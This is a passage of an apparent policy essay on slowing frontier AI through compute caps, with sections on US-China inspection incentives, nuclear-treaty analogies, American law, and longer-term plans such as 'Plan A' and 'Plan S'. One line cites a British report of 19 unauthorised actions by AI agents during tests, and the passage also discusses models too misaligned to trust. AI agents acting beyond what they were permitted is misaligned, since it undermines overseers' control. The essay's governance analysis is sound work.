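A share cap increases the computing power available for serving customers and other permitted work. In the earlier example, it raised the number of chips for these uses from 290,000 to 780,000. If the number of chips serving customers grew in proportion and the number of requests stayed the same, the company could spend about 2.7 times as much compute on each answer. Its products might keep getting better for a while, even as work on the next generation slowed. This would benefit customers, but it would weaken the cap's effect on dangers that come from people using the models, such as cyberattacks.

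Inside the company, the cap does cover AI agents that do research, but it limits them less as inference becomes more efficient. If the compute needed for a given level of performance keeps falling 3.2-fold a year, a fixed number of chips could run about six times as many equally capable agents after 19 months. In the table of production functions, six times the labour is more than enough to restore the old pace if *ρ* is zero, but far too little if it is −0.4.

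### Copying from stronger models

In distillation, a developer trains one model on the output of a stronger one. The new model gains some of the stronger model's abilities without all the computation that produced them, so the FLOP used in its own training can understate what it can do. A company that trained a model with 10^27 FLOP before a cap of 10^25 took effect could use that model to write training data for a successor that complied with the cap.

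A share cap handles this better inside a company, because generating training data counts as capabilities research. But it doesn't stop a developer that is exempt from the cap from paying for access to a leading model, like any other customer, and training on the answers. The leading company can ban this in its terms and look for customers who request suspicious amounts of text, but a careful copier could spread the requests over many accounts.

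Distillation mainly helps followers catch up, and they have less to copy when the leaders slow down. The AI Futures Project therefore expects a purely American slowdown to slow Chinese developers too, since they would have weaker models to distil from and worse algorithms to steal. Parrack says that a lead was never reliable if a rival can erase it by distilling models, stealing weights or copying algorithms. He would use some of the time gained from a slowdown to improve security. So a cap would probably affect the capability of the world's best model more than the gap between that model and its imitators.

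### What happens when the cap ends

Critics of a temporary cap fear an overhang of chips and ideas that companies could not fully use while the cap was in force. Suppose the company with 1 million chips spends a year under the 15 per cent cap while its stock grows to 2.5 million. It uses 375,000 chips for capabilities research on the day before the cap ends, and could use 1.6 million soon afterwards.

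It is uncertain how far progress would catch up after a cap ended. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two extremes. Progress could resume at its old rate, so a one-year pause would delay everything by a year, or it could jump to where it would have been without the pause. The author expects something in between. A cap on research compute should leave a smaller backlog of ideas than a ban on large training runs, because it slows the experiments that produce them. The backlog of chips would be just as large, unless companies had bought fewer because of the cap.

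The June 2026 essay suggests that, over several years, weaker demand for chips would slow hardware improvements, since manufacturers learn by producing in volume, but it notes that this depends on details of the industry that are hard to predict. A six-month pause would be too short to have much of this effect.

The usual answer is to raise the cap gradually, which works only if the increase is slow. If a regulator raised the limit from 15 to 64 per cent over a year, and the company's stock of chips also grew 2.5-fold, its research compute would increase almost elevenfold in that year. If the regulator spread the same increase over three years and the stock of chips kept growing 2.5-fold a year, research compute would increase about fourfold each year.

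Keeping the cap for longer creates a larger overhang. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* points out that this gives every company more to gain by cheating and lets more developers reach the forbidden capabilities with modest resources. A cap that rises steadily eases both problems somewhat while it is still in force. Leicht similarly considers it a blunder to halt AI and later resume in a worse position, but compares pacing to "flattening the curve".

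### When a delay is most useful

A month gained just before models become dangerous is probably worth more than one gained years earlier, because researchers can then study systems that closely resemble the dangerous ones and use capable AI to help. The June 2026 essay calls this period a critical window and argues that a slowdown should lengthen it.

Suppose the window is two years away and would last six months at full speed. If a government halves the pace of progress for the next 12 months and then removes the limit, models reach the window six months later but still pass through it in six months, or possibly less if an overhang makes progress faster after the limit ends. If the government instead halves the pace once models enter the window, the window lasts 12 months. Both policies delay later AI by six months, but the second gives researchers the extra time when they can use it best.

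Nobody knows when the window begins. According to forecasts by Lifland and his colleagues, the world may already be in it, and waiting for clearer evidence could waste the whole opportunity. But if their forecasts are too early, a severe cap in January would use up political support before it was most needed. A mild cap that tightens automatically seems the best response. The trigger for tightening could be a measured increase in the speed of AI research, a rise in the share of compute that goes to internal research, or a jump in benchmark scores. Regulators would also need to watch for diminishing returns. Once researchers have learned what they can from one generation of models, they may need a slightly more capable one to make further progress.

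Staying in the window for a long time is dangerous if nobody uses the time well, because thieves have longer to steal powerful models and more developers can catch up with the leaders.

### What the delay costs

Fist and Khan warn that slowing AI could postpone new cures and abundant robotic labour, but they also argue that moving staff and chips towards practical applications and safety could keep innovation going in other fields. Still, some benefits will depend on models that do not yet exist. If better models would allow a treatment in 2030 and the cap delays those models by a year, patients may have to wait until 2031.

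The benefits lost to delay can be weighed against the reduction in risk. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent every death, which is an extreme case, a year's delay would mean 60 million more deaths, or 0.75 per cent of a world population of 8 billion. Among people alive today, the delay would save more lives than it lost if it reduced the risk of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. If AI would prevent a more realistic 6 million deaths a year, the threshold would be 0.075 points. This comparison leaves out economic losses and treats delay that companies and governments fail to use as having no benefit.

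A cap may also delay progress less than the calculations suggest. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks to months. If a steadier pace prevented such setbacks, companies would recover some of the time they lost to the cap.

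## Getting rival states to accept and enforce the limits

A government can cap computing power only for the companies it controls. If the United States slows its developers and China does not, China may use much of the time gained to catch up. Each government therefore has to compare what it would gain if both slowed development with what it would lose if the other only pretended to.

### What each side stands to gain and lose

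Both countries would gain time to make their systems safe. Both would also benefit from keeping dangerous models away from terrorists and criminals, which US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has described as the aim of talks with China, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China.

An essay in Lawfare, which covers law and national security, says that the winner of an AI race might gain unassailable military dominance, and that a country in second place could face annihilation if war broke out. The essay treats this as a reason not to race, but a government could just as easily take it as a reason to race harder.

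An example with invented numbers shows how inspection affects the choice. Each government scores an open race at 0. Each cell lists the American score first and the Chinese score second.

| | China keeps the limits | China secretly breaks them |
|---|---|---|
| **United States keeps the limits** | 4, 4 | −6, 6 |
| **United States secretly breaks them** | 6, −6 | 0, 0 |

Cooperation is harder in this game than in Carlsmith's, because a government that cheats successfully does better than one that keeps its word. The game fits governments that doubt the danger. Without inspections, both would cheat and get a payoff of 0, although both would get 4 if they complied.

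Now suppose inspectors have a probability *p* of catching the cheat before the violation pays off. The race resumes, and penalties leave the cheat at −2:

value of cheating = 6 × (1 − *p*) − 2 × *p* = 6 − 8*p*

A state gains less from cheating than from keeping the limits once *p*, the chance that inspectors detect the cheating, exceeds 25 per cent. If the only consequence of detection were a return to racing, the threshold would be 33 per cent. Inspectors can therefore deter a violation even if they would probably miss it.

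Reassuring the honest side takes a higher *p*, the chance that inspectors catch a cheat. Suppose the honest side scores −1 when its rival is caught, because it has lost some time. If *p* is 25 per cent, it should sign only if it puts the chance of its rival cheating below 46 per cent. If *p* is 90 per cent, it should sign even if that chance is as high as 73 per cent.

How quickly inspectors work matters as much as how skilled they are. If they have a 10 per cent chance of finding a violation in any given month, they have a 72 per cent chance of catching one that takes a year, but only a 27 per cent chance if it takes three months. A cheat with ten times as many chips could finish a 100-day training run in ten days, which would give the same inspectors about a 3 per cent chance of catching it. A cluster of that size would be easier to spot, but inspectors still need to watch the largest sites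 continuously.

A country that is ahead can tolerate slower detection of cheating. If the United States leads by six months and China cheats for three, the United States is still ahead when it finds out. China has no such margin, so it has more reason to insist on strong inspections of American companies than Americans debating the issue usually assume. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes.

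### Why equal limits may not look fair

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will reject any pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place. The obvious rule, the same percentage cap for everyone, would do that because the United States has about ten times China's computing power, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. The table is based on an assumed 10 million H100-equivalents in the United States and 1 million in China.

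| Rule | American chips for capabilities research | Chinese chips for capabilities research | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap, 64 per cent in both countries | 6.4 million | 640,000 | 10 to 1 |
| 15 per cent in both countries | 1.5 million | 150,000 | 10 to 1 |
| 15 per cent in the United States, 45 per cent in China | 1.5 million | 450,000 | 3.3 to 1 |
| 300,000 chips in each country | 300,000 | 300,000 | 1 to 1 |

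China would probably refuse the second rule, and the United States would certainly refuse the last. They are more likely to agree on something in between, perhaps a ratio that narrows over several years if inspections go well. The United States would then lose part of its lead, but on a timetable it had agreed to.

The United States could also offer chips, or threaten to withhold them. Goldstein and Salib want it to be ready to threaten throttling to bring about a mutual deal. Amodei would pursue talks while "holding the line on export controls". His approach protects the American lead but gives China little reason to sign. A better offer might be to sell more chips to Chinese data centres that accept inspectors, and cut off supplies if the inspectors have to leave.

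Current policy has used up some of this leverage. *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026) describes how the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD resume sales to China in August 2025 for 15 per cent of the revenue, and approved the more capable H200 that December. Washington got money for a concession that it could have traded for inspections. Even so, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reported that the licensed chips still weren't reaching China in September 2026.

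Key technology also reaches China despite the controls. Bloomfield and Gordon (2026), in *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them*, call the controls the worst of both worlds because they fail to stop this while reducing American firms' incentive to invest. Anthropic, by contrast, argues that Chinese developers have world-class talent and stay close by exploiting loopholes, so closing the loopholes would widen the American lead. If that is right, tighter controls would make a slowdown safer for the United States and give China more reason to want a deal.

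### One company, one country or two

A single company can test a measure, as Anthropic is doing with its 14-day wait, but it can't slow frontier AI development for long because OpenAI and Google are close behind. Rules for the whole American industry would solve that problem, but they wouldn't cover Chinese developers.

How long the United States could slow down alone depends on its lead and on how much China slows with it:

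time to catch up = lead ÷ (follower's pace − leader's pace)

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that during an American pause, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Sebastian Raschka calculated in December 2026 that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best public American models, though American companies also have stronger unreleased models. The table shows the result if American developers work at half their usual pace.

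| American lead | China keeps its full pace | China slows to 75 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |

The second column of results reflects the argument that Chinese developers depend on copying American models. If they do, American restraint gains twice as much time. *America First* goes further and suggests that only one country can produce a frontier model and that it might be able to set the pace of AI development alone. But a follower that runs out of models to copy can put more effort into its own research, and nobody has measured how much of China's pace comes from copying, so it would be reckless to rely on the 24-month figure.

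Critics of slowing AI development see any narrowing of the gap between the United States and China as a loss. The University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that cooperating on AI safety can serve US security interests without requiring the United States to slow its own development, trust China or share its best models. Incident reports and common tests would fit this approach, but they would not remove the pressure to release the next model before the safety work is finished.

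Amodei would start with companies, then bring in democracies, then everyone else. Bringing in democracies before other countries has a practical advantage, because the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan supply essential parts of the chip industry. Together with the United States, they could make registration a condition of buying chips. The Toda Peace Institute objects that such a coalition is only a beginning, because the dangers affect everyone and everyone at risk should help write the rules.

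In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, governments coordinate internationally before they regulate seriously at home, but the group now says it may be better to start with domestic rules and expand them. This seems right, because domestic rules would create the auditors and compute records that a treaty needs, and American negotiators could show that their own companies had already accepted whatever they were asking of China. But China would benefit from an American slowdown without limiting itself. Congress could reduce this problem by setting a mild limit at first and tightening it only if China adopted a matching one.

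### Starting with smaller agreements

The two governments could start with narrow bans and reporting duties rather than a cap, and work up to a speed limit like the one Amodei wants for AI that builds AI.

| Agreement | What each side would have to reveal | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tell each other about serious AI incidents | Whatever it chooses to report | The two leaders agreed on a channel in September |
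| Keep people in charge of particular military decisions | Very little that anyone could check | Agreed for nuclear weapons in 2024, and more broadly in November 2026, according to Bessent |
| Share methods for testing dangerous capabilities | Test designs and some results | Proposal |
| Declare large training runs | The location of big clusters and the size of each run | Proposal |
| Delay the use of new models in AI research | Which model did each research job | Proposal for American companies |
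| Cap compute | The number of chips and what they do | Proposal |

Small agreements can build working relationships, but the first two would not slow anything. A less ambitious limit can also be harder to enforce. A 60-day wait for new models would restrict a company less than a strict cap, but foreign inspectors would find it harder to check because they would need to know which model was doing the research. Rival states may therefore have to agree on a ceiling for large training runs before they agree on a speed limit.

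Joint technical work could start before any of this. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the treaty did not take effect until 1990, largely because they disagreed about how to measure the explosions. In 1988 each side measured a test at the other's site. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate? (2025)* cites this Joint Verification Experiment as a case where technical cooperation helped arms control. In a comparable AI experiment, American and Chinese engineers could try to detect a hidden training run in a data centre that contains no secrets.

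Researchers from both countries have begun to discuss such work. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) group verification methods into those based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and examine how the two countries could develop tools that both trust. They present the paper as preparation for dialogue and acknowledge that some methods are more mature than others.

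### What the agreement has to settle

Scher and colleagues propose a coalition in which a US-Chinese Executive Council governs the agreement and a technical body coordinates the restrictions and inspections. Other countries would join in return for security and access to AI infrastructure. Those that refuse would face export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, the coalition would disrupt a project to build superintelligence.

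Scher and colleagues want nearly every country to join because they expect that a deal between just the US and China would last only until the next developer catches up, probably in a couple of years. That is too short for a ban lasting decades but might be long enough for a moderate slowdown. The US and China could therefore start a slowdown on their own, provided that chip suppliers cooperate and neither country moves its research to a third.

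Inspectors need legal powers as well as instruments. AI Frontiers proposes letting them question employees about their work and examine the hardware. The agreement should also specify who may refuse an individual inspector, how quickly states must issue visas, and what happens when an inspector finds a trade secret unrelated to the limits.

Disputes will be common, because unexplained computing is often the result of an accounting mistake. A two-member council would deadlock whenever one member accused the other. The proposal by Scher and colleagues partly avoids this by protecting each country's ability to verify compliance independently, so neither has to wait for a neutral verdict. But a government may be unwilling to show the intelligence behind an accusation, and that intelligence may be wrong.

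The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran offers a model for handling disputes over inspections, but its timetable would be too slow for computing. It allowed up to 24 days to resolve a disagreement between Iran and the inspectors about access to a suspicious site. In that time, about 120,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP, and the owner could then erase the evidence. Under a chip agreement, the disputed cluster should be switched off until the dispute is resolved, and the owner should be compensated if the suspicion proves unfounded.

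Responses also have to match the breach, or governments will ignore small violations to avoid wrecking the agreement. For a cap of 10^26 FLOP, a scale might look like this:

| Finding | Response | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Late or incomplete declaration | The owner corrects it and accepts an extra inspection | 14 days |
| Large amount of unexplained computing | The owner switches off the cluster until inspectors have an explanation | 2 days |
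| Refusal to admit inspectors | The other country may relax its own limit by a set amount | 7 days |
| Confirmed run above the cap | The owner deletes the weights under supervision and gives up the chips | Immediately |
| Repeated or state-directed violations | Sanctions, an end to chip sales and suspension of the agreement | Immediately |

If one great power breaks a limit, the most credible penalty is probably for the other to relax its own limit in return. Either country can do this without anyone's permission, and it carries far less risk than attacking a data centre.

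Governments will also insist on a right to withdraw. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice, which is roughly the time a country with 1 million H100s would need to train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP. The limits and inspections should therefore remain in force until the notice expires, so that the country leaving gets no head start and the other has time to prepare.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

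An essay on the blog Continuations proposes a deal with China to cap the electrical capacity of new data centres. It answers doubts about verification by citing nuclear non-proliferation, where the United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other but still helped build inspections that have lasted more than fifty years.

Nuclear safeguards are a good model for counting AI chips. Like enriched uranium, AI chips come from a few demanding industrial processes, and large quantities need conspicuous buildings. The scale of the task is manageable, since the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already safeguards roughly 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations, about as many as the higher estimate of data centres above 10 megawatts.

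The nuclear model works less well for checking how chips are used. Nuclear work leaves physical traces, and inspectors can find particles of enriched uranium years later by wiping a wall with a cloth. A finished training run may leave nothing but a file. The IAEA also has a fixed quantity to look for. It treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb and aims to detect a diversion of that size within a month. Better algorithms will keep reducing the number of chips needed to train a model of a given capability, so inspectors will have to detect smaller and smaller quantities.

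A US-China agreement would also differ politically from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and places the main inspection duties on the others. It would open both countries' own facilities to inspection, which makes it more like the treaties that Washington and Moscow signed to limit missiles. Those treaties allowed inspectors onto military bases to check weapons kept in known places, while a compute agreement would cover machines that also run banks and hospitals.

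Two failures of nuclear safeguards are relevant to limits on computing power. Before 1991 Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, partly in buildings close to ones that inspectors visited. The IAEA responded in 1997 with a protocol that gave it wider access. Iraq's case is an argument for searching beyond declared data centres. In North Korea, inspectors found evidence in 1992 that the country had understated its plutonium, but it refused access to suspected sites, eventually left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. This shows that detection achieves little if other governments cannot agree on a response.

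A state that complies with an agreement may also find that the other side withdraws anyway. The United States left the Iran deal in 2018 although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was meeting its nuclear commitments. Chinese negotiators have good reason to ask whether an AI agreement would survive the next American election.

### Where the talks stand

As of early December 2026, no government had accepted foreign monitoring of its AI compute or put a binding cap on compute for AI research. The United States and China have agreed to talk and to set up a channel for incidents, and they have agreed on some general principles.

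The United States and China held a single round of AI talks under President Biden, in Geneva in 2024. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* says the talks made no meaningful progress and that Foreign Ministry officials, rather than technical experts, led the Chinese delegation. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China announced a new dialogue as a formal result of the summit. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* noted that Washington had issued no parallel statement.

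Xi went to the White House on 24 September. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that he urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs. They agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House said they also agreed to call AI "super intelligence". Axios reported that the United States had now announced a dialogue as well.

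An incident channel could become useful if it had a fixed procedure. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, recommends a coordinating group with specialist subgroups, including technical officials and people from industry. Members would consult after an incident and review it. Jointly investigating a breach like OpenAI's in July would give both governments practice in exchanging evidence before they had to discuss a suspected violation.

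The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reported that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI and that Washington had tightened controls on chip exports just before the meeting. Bessent said the next day that both leaders wanted humans always involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) pointed out that neither side has explained how it would work.

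Chinese officials and scholars often speak in favour of AI safety. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, called for a "race to the top" and for checking the brakes before setting off. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026), a scholar at Tsinghua University, cites a British report of 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents during tests as evidence that capable systems are hard to control. China also has relevant experience, since its regulators already require developers to register and test models, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

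None of this commits China to slowing down or to admitting American inspectors. Critics cited by ChinaFile expect Beijing to use talks as cover for complaints about export controls. Smith (2026) argues in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* that China has to become properly frightened of AI before a slowdown can work. The White House has to as well, since Trump still treats winning as the way to deal with the risks. The quickest way to test either government would be to propose a joint trial of inspection methods, which would cost little and commit neither to a cap.

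### What American law allows

American companies cannot simply agree to slow down together. The Sherman Act forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint limit on new models could well count as one. A safety motive may not make such a limit legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's claim that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Companies may still slow down individually, and they may jointly ask the government for a law.

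The Defense Production Act lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and gives companies that follow an approved agreement a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power to coordinate medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. A similar agreement could cover common limits on research compute, but it would need the president's support.

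Other parts of the Act let the president collect information from industry and direct scarce resources. Biden relied on the Act when he required developers to report large training runs. Using it to order companies to leave chips out of research would be a much larger step, and a court might find that Congress never intended that use.

Emergency powers are an even weaker basis for a lasting cap. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act covers threats from abroad and transactions with a foreign interest, so it suits limits on chip exports far better than limits on an American company training a model at home. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. A president who tried to take control of data centres would face the same objection.

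The US government can act quickly through export controls. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). Anthropic suspended both models entirely for several weeks to comply, Fortune (2026) reported. But these controls govern who may use a technology and give the government no general power to decide how much research a company does.

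A durable cap therefore needs an act of Congress. The law would have to define the limit, fund a regulator and let inspectors into private data centres. Congress set a precedent for foreign inspections in 1998, when it passed a law to implement the Chemical Weapons Convention. That law allows international inspectors into private American chemical plants and lets the government obtain a warrant if an owner refuses.

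A formal treaty with China would need the support of two-thirds of the Senate. A president could make a political commitment alone, as Obama did with Iran, but a successor could drop it just as easily. An agreement that Congress had written into domestic law would be harder to abandon.

### Who should set the pace

Public support for a law may be easier to find than White House support. josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, cites an Associated Press-NORC poll in which 64 per cent of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent said too slowly.

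Karpf thinks people should take Amodei's warnings just seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power. He notes that Anthropic has been telling investors about a potential $30 trillion market, and he expects profit to determine how technology develops unless regulation changes what is profitable. Antitrust law is another reason to rely on regulation, since companies can argue publicly for a limit but it is legally risky for them to agree on one privately.

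Regulators will still need the companies' knowledge. Only their staff can explain how a proposed limit would affect research, or where a rival might hide that research. Companies should provide this information, while a public authority sets the limit and publishes its reasons. Amodei's call for legislation is compatible with this, although his company sets its own limit under its voluntary measures.

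Other countries would raise a similar objection to a council of two governments, because Washington and Beijing would set the pace for them without giving them a vote. The Toda Peace Institute wants to give authority over the most dangerous systems to a body whose legitimacy extends beyond any one coalition, with the United Nations involved. That would be fairer but slower, and a temporary limit may be needed sooner. The two governments could at least give other members the inspection results and a vote on whether to extend the agreement.

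## Turning a temporary slowdown into a lasting regime

A 15 per cent cap might gain a year, which Dean and Larsen want governments to use to set up a more durable policy. Their two candidates are Plan A, under which the United States and China would jointly manage AI development for a decade or more, and Plan S, the near-halt that Scher and colleagues drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Governments could also let development continue under licences for companies that show their systems are safe enough.

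### What carries over

The chip registry is probably the most valuable thing a temporary slowdown would leave behind. Barnett and colleagues compared five plans for halting dangerous AI and found that all five require substantial control over compute, through tracking chips, monitoring data centres or restricting manufacture. They want international chip tracking to start soon because delay makes it harder.

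Trained inspectors and audited logs would still be useful. Dean and Larsen argue that a government can write binding rules faster once companies have built and tested a disclosure process. Members of the AI Futures Project disagree about whether to slow AI sharply today, but all want to try a moderate slowdown now so that people learn how to run a stricter one. Some equipment could also remain useful if the rules changed. The network recorders in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* can help distinguish training from inference, or confirm that a site runs only approved models.

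A later regime would also keep the agreed units, the definition of capabilities research and the legal power to change a threshold, so negotiators would not have to start again. The 15 per cent figure would probably not last, and neither would an exemption for small developers if governments chose Plan S. China would not trust logs that only an American firm had audited.

Governments can prepare by collecting more information than the temporary rules need. To enforce a share cap, regulators need to know only how many chips each company has, but a registry that also recorded each chip's serial number and the building it is in could support any of the later regimes. IFP, the think tank where Fist and Khan work, recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

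| Destination | What governments must have done first | What inspectors must newly check |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Located nearly all chips and tested monitoring devices that both countries trust | What every research data centre is doing, and which models other sites run |
| Plan S | Registered every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | Whether smaller training runs use approved methods, and whether anyone is doing banned research |
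| Licences or safety cases | Trained assessors whose earlier forecasts have proved accurate | Whether a company operates as it told the regulator it would |

### Plan A: managed international development

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026 as a year-by-year account of what it would like to happen. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Larsen said that development should take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so", instead of one. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as basically an arms control deal, which would let both countries take time over safety without fearing that the other was racing ahead. A contributor to the scenario explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) how it would unfold:

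1. In the late 2020s, the two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips and trace the existing ones. The group estimates that they could find 98.5 per cent.
2. Owners move the chips to licensed data centres that both countries inspect.
3. From the early 2030s, companies train more capable models below a ceiling, which both governments raise at the same rate.
4. In the mid-2030s, they pause at models about as capable as the best human experts, and put those models to work on safety research in guarded data centres.
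5. Around 2040, if they are very certain that the models are aligned, governments give them the final say over a few dangerous decisions, such as launching nuclear weapons. Superintelligence comes later.

AI development in the Plan A scenario is slow only compared with an unrestrained race. By 2036–37, only 8 per cent of Americans in the scenario still have jobs (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo's team, which wrote the scenario, gives Plan A or something like it a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening.

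The monitoring devices should be ready before Plan A begins. Astral Codex Ten expects getting them ready to take one or two years, while *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates a few years of serious effort. The AI Futures Project warns that without the devices, each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips for a while. In the scenario, the two governments ban large-scale AI research for about six months in 2029.

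Plan A then requires far more openness than a cap does. The *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to the scenario, divides data centres into two kinds. Inference sites run only approved models, and only the models' answers may leave. Research sites can train new models, and nearly everything about that work is public, except the weights and some of the data. To keep the weights inside, these sites limit outgoing data to about 1 megabyte per second. A model with a trillion weights could still leak within weeks, but the public also gets a copy of everything that leaves, so a thief would have to disguise the weights as something else.

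The drawback of openness is that secret projects can read the research too. The plan's rough guess is that about 67 per cent of algorithmic progress would leak, compared with 14 per cent if researchers and auditors stayed in sealed sites. The plan accepts this leakage because it treats bad regulation as a greater danger than secret projects, and openness would let outside experts criticise a company's safety claims. It also expects companies to race less for discoveries that rivals could copy at once, though being first could still be profitable.

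### Plan S: a near-halt

Plan S would keep its cap of 10^24 FLOP per training run and its ban on research towards superintelligence for as long as necessary. MIRI's *Summary* adds a lower cap of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, which is further training of an existing model. American and Chinese inspectors on site would both have to approve the smaller runs that need approval, and the agreement's technical body could pause a run.

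A share cap on the largest companies would be poor preparation for a lasting regime that bans some research, because the registry would also have to cover universities and small firms. Inspectors would need interviews and whistleblowers to find out what researchers were working on. They would also check permitted training runs for new methods, which would be evidence of banned research.

Plan S is easier to verify than Plan A in one respect. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* points out that governments could enforce a ban on large-scale AI research with declarations and physical inspections, without seeing each other's code. Plan S may therefore be the only workable option if the slowdown ends before the monitoring devices are ready.

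The two plans differ mainly on who will solve the alignment problem. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could do it in a decade, but finds it plausible that a billion aligned AI researchers of human ability, thinking 100 times as fast, could do it in a few years. Scher and colleagues call relying on AI researchers an irresponsible gamble. They argue that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem or too misaligned to trust, and that more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. Researchers could use a temporary slowdown to gather evidence on this question by measuring how much reliable safety work current models can do under supervision.

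### Licences and safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Carlsmith thinks AI companies should have to make safety cases at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight. He argues that it should be illegal to proceed unless a neutral third party certifies that the company has met clear standards. Licences can also exist alongside a ban. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan that Barnett and colleagues include in their comparison, combines licences based on compute thresholds with a treaty to prevent superintelligence for two decades.

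The AI Futures Project thinks the ideal regime would set limits on assessed risk. A temporary slowdown would give assessors time to practise, and governments could later rely on those who had accurately forecast what new models would do and how often their safeguards would fail. Once licences had replaced the compute cap, inspectors would have to check that companies kept their promises, such as monitoring every internal copy of a model. They could use the compute logs to see where each copy ran.

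A limit on near-term risk gives companies little reason to fund alignment research that will produce results only years later, so governments should probably reserve a minimum share of compute for safety research. Licensing gives officials more discretion than a compute limit does. From the New World's *Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized* objects that this discretion encourages double standards that favour established companies.

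### Replacing old chips

A lasting regime would be easier to enforce if chips could report how they were being used. Manufacturers could build this feature into new chips, but most existing chips would lack it. If every new chip had the feature from now on and the world's stock of AI compute doubled every nine months, the stock would quadruple in 18 months, and chips without the feature would then make up at most a quarter of it.

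If governments cap production, the old chips remain a large share of the stock for longer. The stock doubles every nine months, so factories made half of today's chips in the past nine months. The table shows what happens if they continue at that rate or more slowly, assuming no old chips are retired.

| Chip production | Old chips' share after 18 months | After 36 months | Time until the share is a quarter |
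|---|---|---|---|
| Stock keeps doubling every nine months | 25% | 6% | 18 months |
| Output stays at its recent level | 50% | 33% | 4.5 years |
| Output falls to half that level | 67% | 50% | 9 years |
| No new chips | 100% | 100% | Never |

The falling share in the first row is less reassuring than it looks, because every old chip still exists and could be used in secret.

Rapid chip production also makes a collapse of the agreement more dangerous. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* estimates that the world's compute would increase about 100-fold by 2033 under Plan A, and 100-fold again by 2040. It uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would otherwise take a year could take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

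Plan A tries to prevent this by making the new data centres easy to destroy. The United States would put nearly all of its data centres in Mongolia and China would put its own in Canada, so that each country could reach the other's. The chips would also stop working unless the rival kept sending permission. Forethought doubts that either government would carry out the threat. If China destroyed American data centres after catching the United States cheating, it would lose its own as well, and the Americans might already have copied their best model elsewhere.

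Forethought leans towards limiting hardware first and letting software advance slowly, because it is easier to add chips later than to destroy valuable ones. But better software can leak to secret projects, and getting more out of limited hardware may require models whose reasoning people cannot read.

A one-for-one exchange would let governments cap total computing power while still allowing chips to be replaced. An owner could install a new chip only after inspectors certified that an equal amount of old computing power had been destroyed. At the recent rate of production, replacing the world's entire stock would take 18 months, and at half that rate it would take three years. The exchange would waste working hardware, so governments should first try monitoring devices that attach to existing machines. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo's team puts the initial cost of its verification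 hardware at less than $10 billion.

### Rules for changing or ending the limits

Of the long-term plans, MIRI's agreement has the most detailed rules for changing its limits. In an emergency, the head of its technical body may alter a key threshold for up to 30 days, after which the American and Chinese members of the Executive Council must approve the change. Member states review the agreement every three years. A country must give 12 months' notice before leaving, and during that time the others can make sure it does not keep the means to build superintelligence.

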